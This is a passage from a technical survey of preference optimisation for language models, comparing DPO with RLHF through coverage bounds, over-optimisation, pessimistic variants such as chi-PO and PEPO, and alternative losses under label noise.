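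DPO training changes the probabilities of responses nobody compared, and the preference data cannot show whether those changes are good. The KL penalty does not rule out bad changes. The KL-regularised objective penalises a policy for writing, for example, insults that the reference policy rarely writes, but the DPO loss uses the reference policy only in the log-ratios of the compared responses.

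### Coverage

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, work out how much of the response space the data must contain. They assume that the compared responses come from the reference policy, and say that it covers a policy $\pi$ with constant $C$ if

$$\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} \le C$$

If $\pi$ produces some response 30% of the time and the reference policy produces it 1% of the time, $C$ is at least 30. Global coverage means one constant $C_{\text{glo}}$ works for every policy. Local coverage requires a constant $C_{\text{loc}}$ only for policies within a given KL divergence of the reference policy.

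Song and colleagues then assume that the learned rewards have a small mean squared error, $\varepsilon$, on the reference policy's responses. Under this assumption, DPO falls short of the best possible KL-regularised objective by at most a constant times $C_{\text{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. For two-stage RLHF, the bound is a constant times $C_{\text{loc}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, which is never larger and can be much smaller. The factors $C_{\text{glo}}$ and $C_{\text{loc}}$ appear because the error is small on average over the reference policy's responses, while performance depends on the trained and optimal policies' responses.

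RLHF needs only local coverage because its second stage samples responses from the current policy, without new human labels, and measures the KL divergence on them. If the reward model's outputs stay between $-R'$ and $R'$, which developers can enforce by clipping, no policy's learned reward can exceed the reference policy's by more than $2R'$. The RLHF policy's learned reward minus its KL penalty must be at least the reference policy's learned reward, so its KL divergence is at most $2R'/\beta$. DPO has no such limit because its implicit reward can take any value on responses outside the data.

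Song and colleagues prove with an example that DPO needs global coverage. In the example, the reference policy generates $y_1$ and $y_2$ but never $y_3$. After training, the implicit rewards of $y_1$ and $y_2$ are both too low by the same small amount. Their difference is still correct, so the loss is at its minimum. But both responses are slightly less likely than under the optimal policy, and the leftover probability goes to $y_3$. With $\beta = 0.1$, an error of 0.01 in the rewards gives $y_3$ a probability of 9.5%. Since the reference policy never generates $y_3$, the KL divergence is infinite and the policy's objective is minus infinity.

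A language model gives every response some probability, so the damage in practice is finite. If the reference policy wrote $y_3$ with probability $10^{-30}$, the 9.5% would add about 6.3 to the KL divergence. At $\beta = 0.1$ that raises the KL penalty by 0.63, in addition to whatever harm $y_3$ does. Global coverage also holds formally when every response has some probability, but its constant can be too large to be useful. If the policy class contains every distribution over $10^{470}$ responses, $C_{\text{glo}}$ is at least $10^{470}$. The local constant can be huge too. Song and colleagues calculate that a policy with a KL divergence of only 1 from the reference policy may write a response 1% of the time even though the reference policy is about $e^{100}$ times less likely to write it. The theorem gives a reason why RLHF can be safer on narrow data, but it doesn't predict how much safer.

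Song and colleagues also tested a remedy, HyPO, which keeps the DPO loss and adds a KL penalty measured on fresh, unlabelled samples from the current policy. On the Reddit summaries, with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, HyPO lowered the KL divergence from 69 to 49 and raised the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, from 44.4% to 50.5%. With Llama 3 8B, it raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 28.4% to 30.7%. HyPO needs no reward model, but it must generate text during training, and its summaries still did worse than published PPO results.

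### A bound on the number of pairs

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, prove a bound that shows how the number of pairs and the coverage interact. It applies to $\chi$PO, their modified version of DPO. Let $\bar\pi$ be any policy one would like to match, and let $J$ be expected reward without the KL penalty. With a suitable $\beta$, the trained policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies

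$$J(\bar\pi) - J(\hat\pi) \;\lesssim\; V_{\max}\,e^{2R_{\max}}\sqrt{\frac{C^{\bar\pi}\,\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$, where the sign $\lesssim$ hides a fixed constant.

The number of pairs is $n$, and because of the square root, halving the shortfall takes four times as many pairs. $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies in the class. The bound depends only on its logarithm, so squaring the number of policies doubles the pairs needed. But for a network with 7 billion 16-bit weights, that logarithm is about $8 \times 10^{10}$, far more than the number of pairs in any preference dataset. The bound therefore shows what makes learning harder, but a developer can't use it to decide how many pairs to buy.

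The coverage constant $C^{\bar\pi}$ is the average of $\bar\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ over responses from $\bar\pi$, so it is at most the maximum ratio. In the three-response example, it is 1.75 for the optimal policy at $\beta = 1$ and 3.3 at $\beta = 0.5$. $R_{\max}$ is the range of the true rewards, and $V_{\max}$ is the largest implicit reward gap that the policy class allows. Raising $R_{\max}$ from 1 to 2 multiplies the number of pairs required by $e^4$, or about 55, not counting any change in $V_{\max}$.

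The proof assumes Bradley-Terry preferences, pairs sampled from the reference policy, and a policy class that contains the optimum of $\chi$PO's objective. The comparable guarantee for DPO replaces $C^{\bar\pi}$ with the largest coverage constant of any policy in the class. DPO can overestimate a policy that the data barely cover and choose it for that reason, even when a good, well-covered policy is available.

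### Why a wide reward range is costly

The exponential factor comes from the shape of the logistic function. If $n$ annotators compare the same two responses and each prefers the first with probability $p$, the estimated log-odds have a variance of about

$$\frac{1}{n\,p(1-p)}$$

The term $p(1-p)$, the curvature of the logistic loss, is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ and about 0.01 at $p = 0.99$. Estimating the log-odds with a standard error of 0.2 therefore takes 100 comparisons in the first case and about 2,500 in the second. When one response nearly always wins, another win adds little information about how much better it is. For a reward gap of 10, the worse response wins about once in 22,000 comparisons, and if a dataset contains no such win, a gap of 20 fits it just as well.

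Intermediate responses can make the estimated reward gap between two responses more precise. Suppose two responses differ in reward by 10, and nine others lie between them at intervals of 1. Comparing the two directly $n$ times gives an estimate with a variance of about $22{,}000/n$. Splitting the same $n$ comparisons evenly among the ten neighbouring pairs and adding up the estimated gaps gives a variance of about $510/n$.

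### Margin and connectivity

A wide gap is bad for estimating the size of a difference but good for getting the order right, since a moderate error won't reverse it. Pukdee and colleagues combine the two effects in a bound on accuracy, here the share of test pairs that the learned scores put in the same order as the true scores. The margin of a pair is its true score gap. The other quantity is the connectivity of the comparisons:

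$$\lambda = \inf_{f,g}\;\frac{\text{mean of } (\Delta_f - \Delta_g)^2 \text{ over compared pairs}}{\text{variance of } f-g \text{ over test responses}}$$

Here $f$ and $g$ are any two score functions the model can represent, and $\Delta_f$ is the gap that $f$ gives a pair. Connectivity is low if two functions can differ greatly on the test responses while giving the same gap to nearly every compared pair. Suppose annotators compare response A with B and C with D, but never compare A or B with C or D. Adding 5 to the scores of both C and D changes neither gap, so $\lambda$ is zero if the model can represent that change.

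For any threshold $k$, the accuracy is at least the share of test pairs with a margin above $k$, minus a term proportional to $1/(k^2\lambda)$. That term also depends on the complexity of the score functions and shrinks with more data.

Pukdee and colleagues tested this on their 16 synthetic items. Spacing the true scores evenly, without changing their order, raised accuracy considerably when there were few comparisons. Most of the gain was on the pairs whose scores had been closest. They also varied how the losing responses were chosen. When these were almost all very bad or almost all very good, connectivity and accuracy were both low. But high connectivity didn't guarantee high accuracy, and increasing it helped only when the margins were already large.

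They then trained linear reward models on top of a frozen Llama 3.1 8B, using 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets, and tested every model on UltraFeedback. The training datasets included Anthropic's HH-RLHF, PKU-SafeRLHF, which focuses on safety, and SHP, which comes from Reddit.

| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
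| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

Reward models trained on SHP did better than those trained on the two safety-oriented sets, despite SHP's smaller margins, which fits the theory. But PKU-SafeRLHF gave slightly better results than HH-RLHF even though its connectivity was much lower, and four datasets are too few to separate the effect of connectivity from that of subject matter. These were explicit reward models, so the results don't show how DPO policies would compare.

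### Choosing pairs to label

*Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (Han, Goyal and Ma, 2026) starts from the fact that generating a response is much cheaper than labelling a pair. Eight responses to a prompt form 28 possible pairs, and a developer can pay to label only the most useful ones.

In Han and colleagues' analysis, the choice of pairs affects the final DPO policy through an information matrix. For logistic regression, this matrix is a sum over pairs, and a pair contributes more if $p(1-p)$ is large and if its implicit reward gap responds strongly to the weights. Han and colleagues choose pairs that reduce uncertainty in the directions of weight space that affect the KL-regularised objective, since precision in other directions would not improve the policy. They prove matching upper and lower bounds on the policy's shortfall. In experiments on film reviews and Anthropic's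 dialogues, their selection rules consistently needed fewer labels than common alternatives.

The best choice of comparisons depends on the unknown rewards, because $p(1-p)$ depends on them. All candidates also come from the reference policy, so choosing well among them cannot add responses that this policy almost never generates.

### Adding ratings

A rating of each response shows directly how large a difference is. Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, propose two ways to add it. One, RDPO, subtracts a multiple of the rating gap from the implicit reward gap inside the DPO loss. This is the same as running DPO with a reference policy that already favours highly rated responses. The other, ML-RDPO, keeps the DPO loss and adds a squared error:

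$$\log(1+e^{-u}) + \frac{(g-u)^2}{2V}$$

where $u$ is the implicit reward gap, $g$ the rating gap and $V$ the assumed variance of the ratings' noise. The curvature of the squared error is the same for every gap, so large gaps are no harder to estimate than small ones. In the bound for ML-RDPO, a factor of $e^{R_{\max}}R_{\max}^2$ gives way to $R_{\max}^2 + V$ when that is smaller. With a reward range of 5 and $V = 1$, this reduces the factor from about 3,700 to 26. The worst-case coverage constant remains, because a rating also concerns only responses in the dataset.

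Viano and colleagues trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback, whose ratings come from GPT-4. Across two benchmarks, RDPO had the highest win rate in three of six comparisons and came second or third in the rest. When they swapped the two ratings in up to 30% of the pairs, RDPO got much worse with settings that relied heavily on the ratings, but hardly changed with settings that relied on them less. ML-RDPO can also be trained when only part of the data has ratings, and it still beat DPO with half of the ratings missing. The experiments did not include ratings from people, who may use a scale less consistently than GPT-4.

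### Over-optimisation

With limited coverage, longer training can lead to over-optimisation. Training keeps widening the implicit reward gaps on the training pairs but also shifts the policy's probability to responses whose implicit rewards are wrong. Researchers first studied this with explicit reward models, and Rafailov and colleagues were among those who reported it for direct methods in 2024. Huang and colleagues distinguish it from ordinary overfitting because the errors arise on unlabelled responses that the policy has started to produce.

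In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) ran DPO on UltraFeedback for several epochs, or passes through the data, and had a judge compare each model's answers with those it gave before training. The win rate rose during the first few epochs and then fell sharply for every base model they tried. Stopping when the loss on held-out pairs was lowest did not select the best model, because that loss, like the training loss, measures only responses already in the dataset.

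A stronger KL penalty gives only weak protection against overestimated rewards. With a reward range of 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy can still make a response up to about 22,000 times as likely as it is under the reference policy, so overestimating the reward of a rare response can have a large effect. Huang and colleagues also construct a case in which DPO either over-optimises or stays too close to the reference policy, whatever the value of $\beta$.

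### Pessimism

The usual answer in reinforcement learning from fixed data is pessimism, which means preferring responses that the data show to be good over those that merely might be. Huang and colleagues build pessimism into $\chi$PO by changing one line of DPO. If $\rho$ is the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference policy's, DPO scores a response by $\beta\log\rho$ and $\chi$PO by $\beta(\rho + \log\rho)$. The extra term corresponds to a penalty on the average of $\rho$ over the policy's own responses, which is the coverage constant $C^\pi$. For the same reward range and $\beta$, $\chi$PO's optimal policy can raise a response's probability by a factor of only about 11.

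Many public datasets violate $\chi$PO's condition that the pairs come from the reference policy. Barla and colleagues avoid this condition with an ensemble, PEPO. They split the pairs into a few subsets, train a separate DPO-style policy on each, assign each response roughly the lowest probability it gets from any policy, and rescale the probabilities to sum to one. If two policies give three responses probabilities of (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.1, 0.4), the minima are (0.5, 0.1, 0.1), and rescaling yields (0.71, 0.14, 0.14), which shifts probability toward the response both policies favor.

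With two or three members, the ensemble's win rate rose and then stayed level instead of falling. At each method's best epoch, PEPO won 76.1% of comparisons with the untrained Llama model, and $\chi$PO won 70.7%. On Mistral 7B, PEPO won 87.2% and $\chi$PO won 82.8%. Larger ensembles did worse on the 7-billion-parameter models because each member had less data. PEPO also takes longer to generate text, and it doesn't produce a single set of weights that developers could train further. Its proof covers only finite tables of prompts and responses, and the bound grows with the square of the number of responses.

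Pessimism can also apply to each comparison. *LatentCP-DPO* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses conformal prediction, which sets aside labelled examples to determine which outcomes a model can safely exclude. If only one winner remains plausible for a pair, the training objective favours a predicted probability of $1-\epsilon$ for that winner, where $\epsilon$ is a chosen tolerance below one half, and if both remain plausible, it favours 50%. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, a response that annotators prefer 99% of the time still gets a target of 90%, and Liu and colleagues prove that more unlabelled training examples need not remove this kind of bias. In their main experiment, which used rankings of six responses, the method was correct on 66.6% of pairs, a negligible gain over DPO's 66.5%.

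### Fresh pairs from the current policy

Labelling new responses during training addresses the cause of the problem. In the opening example, a policy that wrote an insult nine times out of ten would soon produce pairs containing the insult, and annotators would reject it. The labelled data would then cover whatever responses the policy starts to favour, whereas HyPO's unlabelled samples can only keep the policy near the reference policy.

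Fresh pairs may also ease the problem of wide reward ranges. Viano and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Chen and colleagues in which generating new responses moves the exponential factor into a term of the bound that shrinks faster as data accumulate. Researchers conjecture that the factor is unavoidable with a fixed dataset.

Experiments support the same conclusion. Song and colleagues cite 2024 work by Tang and colleagues, who repeatedly found that online methods beat offline ones. After testing several explanations, Tang and colleagues concluded that sampling from the current policy was indispensable. The 2026 finding on iterative DPO agrees, although its labels came from a preference model, whose training data limit how far the labels can be trusted.

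Sampling from the current policy doesn't guarantee useful comparisons, because a good response that the policy almost never writes will almost never appear in a pair. Barla and colleagues note that online DPO and the Nash method have no way to seek out responses whose quality is uncertain. They suggest directing labels towards responses on which the members of an ensemble disagree, but they have not tested this.

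## Why the logistic loss and not another?

DPO applies the logistic loss to the implicit reward gap $u$ of each pair, but statisticians train classifiers with many other losses. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) replaces the logistic loss with a general function $f(u)$, which must be convex and must decrease at $u = 0$ so that training starts by favouring the chosen response. The squared loss gives IPO, and the hinge loss gives SLiC, though Zhao and colleagues applied SLiC to plain log-probabilities, without a reference policy.

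Reinforcement learning still reduces to classification when another loss replaces the logistic loss. If the policy can be any distribution, the policy that minimises the new loss is the KL-regularised optimum for the reward that minimises the same loss on the same pairs. The choice of loss determines which reward that is.

### What each loss estimates

Suppose annotators prefer the first of two responses with probability $p$, where $p$ is above one half. The expected loss is $p f(u) + (1-p) f(-u)$, and for a smooth $f$ its slope is zero where

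$$p\,f'(u) = (1-p)\,f'(-u)$$

The expected logistic loss is minimized at the log-odds, and the expected squared loss, with $(u-\tfrac12)^2$, at $u = (2p-1)/2$. For the hinge loss $\max(0, 1-u)$, the expected loss has slope $1-2p$ between $-1$ and $1$. When $p > \tfrac12$ this slope is negative, so the expected loss falls until the corner at $u = 1$ and rises after that.

| Loss | $f(u)$ | $p = 0.6$ | $p = 0.8$ | $p = 0.99$ | $p = 1$ |
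|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | $\log(1+e^{-u})$ | 0.41 | 1.39 | 4.60 | infinite |
| Squared (IPO) | $(u-\tfrac12)^2$ | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Hinge (SLiC) | $\max(0,1-u)$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 or more |
| Exponential | $e^{-u}$ | 0.20 | 0.69 | 2.30 | infinite |
| Truncated squared | $\max(0,1-u)^2$ | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 1 or more |
| Savage | $1/(1+e^{u})^2$ | 0.41 | 1.39 | 4.60 | infinite |

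Under the Bradley-Terry model the log-odds are the reward gap, so the logistic loss is the natural choice for anyone who accepts that model and wants the KL-regularised optimum. The Savage loss also recovers the log-odds, but it isn't convex, and its slope vanishes on pairs that the trained model gets badly wrong. The exponential loss recovers half the log-odds, which has the same effect as doubling $\beta$ in DPO. The hinge loss recovers only the direction of the preference, so a pair on which 60% of annotators agree moves the policy as far as one on which 99% agree.

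If both responses in each pair are drawn independently from the same source, the score fitted with the squared loss is a response's average win rate against that source, up to a constant. Tang and colleagues note that this needs no assumption about the annotators. IPO uses the squared loss, so its policy is then the KL-regularised optimum when the reward is the win rate.

Adjusting $\beta$ removes some of the differences in the table. Near $u = 0$ every smooth loss resembles a parabola, and Tang and colleagues show that the ratio $|f''(0)/f'(0)|$ there measures how strongly the loss holds the policy to the reference policy. The ratio is 1/2 for the logistic loss and 2 for the squared loss with a target of 1/2, so DPO needs a $\beta$ four times as large to move the policy equally far. This fourfold adjustment works only for weak preferences, since the logistic value in the table is about four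 times the squared value at $p = 0.6$ but more than nine times at $p = 0.99$.

### Separable data

Most preference datasets label each pair only once, so in the training loss the chosen response always wins its pair, as in the last column of the table. The data are separable if some setting of the model's weights orders every training pair correctly. A large network often has such a setting, and training can then keep lowering the logistic loss indefinitely by widening the gaps between chosen and rejected responses.

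The gaps grow more and more slowly. At a large gap $u$, the slope of the logistic loss is about $-e^{-u}$, so if training moved a gap directly, each doubling of the training time would add about 0.7 to it. But at $\beta = 0.1$, adding 0.7 to the gap makes the chosen response about 1,000 times more likely relative to the rejected one.

The hinge and truncated squared losses stop increasing the gap once it reaches 1, and IPO's squared loss reduces any gap above 1/2. The exponential and Savage losses, like the logistic loss, always favor a larger gap, though their gradients shrink toward zero as the gap becomes large.

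### The argument for IPO

Azar and colleagues (2024) proposed IPO because the KL penalty stops constraining the policy when the implicit reward gap can grow without bound. If two responses are equally likely under the reference policy and the first wins every comparison, DPO drives the first response's probability towards 1 whatever the value of $\beta$. IPO stops at an implicit reward gap of 1/2, so $\beta$ still controls how far the policy moves from the reference. The first response ends up with a probability of 0.62 at $\beta = 1$ and 0.993 at $\beta = 0.1$.

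Tang and colleagues repeat a three-response example from Azar and colleagues, in which $y_1$ beats the other two and $y_2$ beats $y_3$. With a uniform reference policy, DPO again pushes the probability of $y_1$ towards 1. The scores that minimize IPO's squared loss are 1/3, 0 and −1/3, which give $y_1$ a probability of 0.45 at $\beta = 1$ and 0.96 at $\beta = 0.1$.

If annotators really were unanimous, one could defend DPO's solution, since an infinite reward gap outweighs any KL penalty. The case against DPO is stronger for a pair that only one person judged but on which 70% of annotators would pick the chosen response. The true log-odds are 0.85, but DPO's loss keeps falling as the fitted log-odds rise far above that. IPO also overfits the single label, with a target gap of 0.5 instead of the correct 0.2, but its error on a pair it fits exactly can never exceed 1.

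Developers have simpler ways to keep the gaps finite. They can stop training early, which limits how far the weights can move from their starting point, as *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* (Agarwal, Dann and Marinov, 2025) explains. The very small learning rates usual in DPO have a similar effect over a fixed number of steps. Developers can also use label smoothing, which treats each recorded choice as correct with probability $1-\epsilon$. At $\epsilon = 0.1$, the loss for a pair with one label is lowest at a gap of $\log 9$, or about 2.2.

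Tang and colleagues also point out that preferences are almost never deterministic, and that the logistic loss is reasonably well behaved when they aren't. This randomness helps when similar pairs have conflicting labels and the network has to compromise between them, but it helps less once the network has memorised each pair separately.

### Curvature

Agarwal and colleagues favour the squared loss for a related reason. Its curvature is 2 everywhere, whereas the curvature of the logistic loss shrinks exponentially as the gap grows. If a loss has a curvature of at least $c$ and a model's expected loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum, the mean squared error of the model's gaps is at most $2\varepsilon/c$. They use this to bound the KL divergence between the trained policy and the ideal policy for that loss. The bound also depends on how well the data cover the ideal policy's responses.

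They tested both losses on the Reddit summaries with a 770-million-parameter T5 model, trying $\beta$ values of 0.1, 0.5 and 1 and using Gemini 1.0 Ultra as the judge. Both losses improved the summaries at a similar rate at first. The logistic loss reached its best result after about 2,000 steps and then collapsed, while the squared loss stayed near its peak. By the end of training, the average log-ratio gap was about 73 with the logistic loss and 4.7 with the squared loss. At $\beta = 0.1$, a log-ratio gap of 73 is an implicit reward gap of 7.3, where the logistic loss has a curvature of only 0.00066. At that curvature, the same excess loss allows a mean squared error about 3,000 times as large as with the squared loss.

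The bound supports choosing the squared loss only if the annotators' preference probabilities rise in a straight line with the reward gap, because it assumes that some policy in the class matches the best gap for every pair. Agarwal and colleagues concede that this is less realistic than the Bradley-Terry model. Both losses also produced their best summaries at about the same time, so a developer who evaluated the summaries regularly and stopped after 2,000 steps would have avoided the collapse. The squared loss still makes the choice of stopping point less critical, which helps when evaluation is expensive.

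### Proper losses

A loss for probability forecasts is proper if its expected value is lowest when the forecast equals the true probability. Applying a proper loss to reward gaps also requires a link function, which converts a gap $u$ into a probability. DPO combines cross-entropy with the logistic function. IPO combines the squared error of the forecast with the straight line $u + \tfrac12$, which can give values below 0 or above 1.

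In *DPO Unchained*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) generalise DPO on this basis, starting from a theory of human choice that is broader than the Bradley-Terry model and lets annotators decline to choose. Their main theorem states that for any loss that strictly decreases in $u$ and any strictly increasing link function, there is a strictly proper loss that connects the two. They conclude that developers can pair any such loss, convex or not, with any choice model the theory allows. Their framework also covers variants of DPO that add a fixed margin or correct for length, but excludes IPO's full squared loss, which rises again once the gap passes its target.

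This freedom is limited. A proper loss has two parts, one for each outcome. The developer chooses one, and the theorem gives the other. Preference data list the chosen response first, so training uses the same part for every pair. The fitted gap $u$ then satisfies $p f'(u) = (1-p) f'(-u)$, which does not involve a choice model. With the exponential loss, the fitted gap is half the log-odds whether or not annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model. The theorem therefore justifies a loss under many choice models, but training recovers the annotators' reward gaps only if the annotators follow a choice model that matches the loss.

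### Guarantees for restricted models

Surrogate consistency is usually stated for a predictor that can be any function. Mohri and Zhong's first conclusion in *Mind the Gap* (2026) is that none of this guarantee remains when the predictor must come from a restricted class, such as neural networks.

Mohri and Zhong's proof uses a pair of nearly identical responses. Suppose some settings of the weights order the pair correctly, but none can separate the two scores by more than 0.01. If all the data concern this pair, the lowest possible logistic loss is 0.688. A model that gives both responses the same score has a loss of 0.693, an excess of only 0.005, but it fails to order them, which Mohri and Zhong count as an error. As the responses become more similar, the excess loss approaches zero while the error rate stays at 100%. So no general bound can guarantee a small error rate from a small excess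 loss, for the logistic loss or any other standard loss.

Mohri and Zhong consider language models subject to this result because they are continuous functions. But the proof needs pairs whose gap is tiny under every setting of the weights. If a model's scores can grow without limit, it can give a large gap to any pair it can order correctly, and the theorem doesn't apply. For that case, Mohri and Zhong prove that driving the logistic loss to zero on finitely many separable pairs gives a perfect ordering, because every pair in the wrong order has a loss of at least $\log 2$. With 1,000 pairs, an average loss below $(\log 2)/1000$, or about 0.0007, means that all of them are in the right order. This guarantee depends on the same growth of gaps that Azar and colleagues object to, and it covers only the pairs in the data.

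Fine-tuning in practice lies between the two cases, because short training runs and small adapters limit the gaps. Mohri and Zhong's remedy is to add a margin $\gamma$, replacing $f(u)$ with $f(u-\gamma)$. Every pair in the wrong order then has a loss of at least $f(-\gamma)$, so the error rate is at most the average loss divided by $f(-\gamma)$. The margin also changes the gap that minimises the loss. With the logistic loss and a margin of 1, a pair in which annotators prefer one response 80% of the time gets a gap of 2.15 instead of 1.39. If annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model, training would therefore push the policy beyond the KL-regularised optimum.

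They then rank losses by this bound. If a model can produce gaps of at most 1 and the margin is 2, the lowest error rate the bound can guarantee is 62% with the logistic loss, 44% with a squared hinge loss and 30% with a cubed one. A model that reaches a gap of 1 in the right direction on every pair makes no errors under any of these losses, so the ranking reflects the strength of the guarantee, not the quality of the model. Steeper losses are also more sensitive to bad labels. On a pair with a gap of −5, the logistic loss is about 5 and the cubed hinge loss is 216.

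The proposed method, SA-DPO, keeps the logistic loss and makes the margin proportional to the difference in meaning between the two responses. With Llama 3 8B on UltraFeedback, accuracy on clearly different test pairs was 76.6% for DPO, 78.0% for SimPO (a variant with a fixed margin and no reference policy) and 79.0% for SA-DPO. On the most ambiguous fifth of the pairs, it was 59%, 65% and 70%. The paper's explanation is hard to reconcile with the result on 100 nearly identical pairs, where SA-DPO produced an average gap of 6.3 and DPO 1.7. SA-DPO's margin is close to zero on these pairs and its loss almost equals DPO's, so something other than the margin presumably caused the difference.

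### When the link is unknown

Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, assumes that the preference probability rises with the reward gap but leaves the shape of the link function open. In his simulations the true link is an equal mixture of two steep logistic curves, one shifted by $s$ to the left and the other by $s$ to the right. At $s = 1.5$ it distorts what the logistic loss estimates:

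| True gap | Preference probability | Gap fitted by the logistic loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.04 |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 1.10 |
| 2.0 | 0.94 | 2.76 |

The order is right, but the smallest gap has almost vanished and the largest has grown. Changing $\beta$ multiplies all three gaps by the same factor, so it can't restore their proportions.

Kallus learns the policy anyway by using the fact that the optimal policy's log-ratio gap is the true reward gap divided by $\beta$. The preference probability is therefore an unknown increasing function of the log-ratio gap, with $\beta$ absorbed into the function. Econometricians call this a single-index model, because the probability depends on the prompt and the two responses only through one number. The data cannot determine the scale of that number, so Kallus chooses a KL budget and scales the log-ratios until the policy's KL divergence equals that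 budget.

The data can determine more than the order of the gaps, because for any three responses A, B and C, the gap from A to C must equal the gap from A to B plus the gap from B to C. A distorted scale would violate these sums, so with enough variety in the comparisons, the gaps are known up to a constant factor. This argument needs at least three responses per prompt, since two responses give only one gap.

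Kallus develops three learners:

- PSPO alternates between updating the policy and refitting the best non-decreasing link function.
- OSPO looks at pairs with similar log-ratio gaps under the current policy, measures how often the first response wins among them, and uses that share as the predicted probability.
- RSPO does without a link and compares pairs with other pairs. In its practical version, it applies the logistic loss to the sum of two pairs' log-ratio gaps.

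A weakness of OSPO is that reversing all of a policy's preferences leaves the fit unchanged. Kallus resolves this by checking on separate data whether the learned gaps correlate positively with the labels.

He simulated 1,000 comparisons among ten possible actions and repeated the experiment 1,000 times. All the methods did well when the link was logistic. As $s$ grew, the rewards of the DPO and RSPO policies fell. PSPO did less well overall but was hardly affected by the change in the link, and OSPO did best throughout. These results are for a small network and a link designed to be far from logistic. The method also assumes that one link holds for every prompt, which fails if, for example, annotators are more reliable on arithmetic than on style.

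### Wrong labels

Random labelling errors change the link in a simple way. If the recorded winner is wrong with probability $\epsilon$, independently of the pair, a response that deserves to win with probability $p$ is recorded as the winner with probability

$$\tilde p = \epsilon + (1-2\epsilon)\,p$$

With $\epsilon = 0.1$, a response that should always win has a recorded win rate of 90%. The logistic loss estimates the log-odds of the recorded win rate $\tilde p$, which are closer to zero than the true log-odds, and the gap is largest for strong preferences.

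If $\epsilon$ is known and below one half, one can construct a loss $\tilde f$ that averages out to the right value. Its average over correct and flipped labels has to equal the loss on clean labels, for both possible winners:

$$(1-\epsilon)\tilde f(u) + \epsilon\tilde f(-u) = f(u), \qquad (1-\epsilon)\tilde f(-u) + \epsilon\tilde f(u) = f(-u)$$

Solving these two equations gives

$$\tilde f(u) = \frac{(1-\epsilon)f(u) - \epsilon f(-u)}{1-2\epsilon}$$

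For the logistic loss $f(-u) = f(u) + u$, so the corrected loss is

$$\log(1+e^{-u}) - \frac{\epsilon}{1-2\epsilon}\,u$$

Label smoothing with the same $\epsilon$ gives $\log(1+e^{-u}) + \epsilon u$. The extra terms have opposite signs, because the correction undoes the shrinkage that wrong labels cause, whereas smoothing adds more. The best gaps for $\epsilon = 0.1$ are:

| True $p$ | Logistic | Corrected | Smoothed |
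|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.26 |
| 0.8 | 1.05 | 1.39 | 0.81 |
| 0.99 | 2.11 | 4.60 | 1.47 |
| Pair with one label, fitted exactly | infinite | infinite | 2.20 |

The corrected loss recovers the true log-odds when each pair has many labels. On separable data it makes the problem worse, because the loss falls without limit as the gap grows, with a slope never flatter than −0.125. Training therefore keeps widening the gap, as in the unweighted version of DPO that failed for Rafailov and colleagues. Smoothing is biased but keeps the gaps finite, so it may well be safer for a large model trained on pairs with one label each.

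Random flips harm the squared loss less than the logistic loss. The gap that minimizes the squared loss becomes $(1-2\epsilon)(2p-1)/2$, so at $\epsilon = 0.1$ every gap shrinks by a fifth. A smaller $\beta$ corrects this exactly, but no single $\beta$ corrects the gaps under the logistic loss. Kallus's approach also still works, because the flips only replace the link with another increasing one.

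Symmetric losses need neither a correction nor an adjustment. A loss is symmetric if $f(u) + f(-u)$ equals the same constant $c$ for every gap, and its expected value under random flips is then

$$(1-\epsilon)f(u) + \epsilon f(-u) = (1-2\epsilon)f(u) + \epsilon c$$

Since $\epsilon$ only rescales and shifts the loss, the same model minimises it whether the labels are clean or noisy. This holds for any model class and doesn't require knowing $\epsilon$.

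A symmetric loss discards all information about the size of a preference. The only convex symmetric losses are straight lines, whose gradient stays constant as the gap grows. A non-convex example is $1-\sigma(u)$, the probability that the model assigns to the wrong winner. When one response is preferred with probability $p$ above one half, the expected value of this loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so the best gap is infinite whether $p$ is 60% or 99%. A symmetric loss can therefore protect the order of the responses against noise, but it doesn't estimate the KL-regularised optimum. Mohri and Zhong add that bounded losses, which include $1-\sigma(u)$, give weak guarantees under their margin approach.

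All these results assume that errors are equally likely on every pair. Annotators probably make more mistakes on close pairs than on obvious ones, in which case neither a constant correction nor a symmetric loss has the same guarantee.

### Controlled comparisons

Experiments that favour a new loss often compare it with DPO at only a few settings. Zhou and colleagues, for instance, tested a non-convex loss on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model at three settings. Its win rates against the exponential loss, averaged over two runs, were 44.6%, 54.5% and 53.0%. This is too little evidence to show that giving up convexity helps.

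Tang and colleagues ran the most thorough comparison. They trained summarisation models with all six losses in the table at the start of this section, using values of $\beta$ from 0.01 to 100 and two learning rates, and evaluated each model every 2,000 steps up to 20,000. They used an 11-billion-parameter preference model as the ground truth. For every loss, performance rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. All six losses reached a similar best performance at a similar KL divergence.

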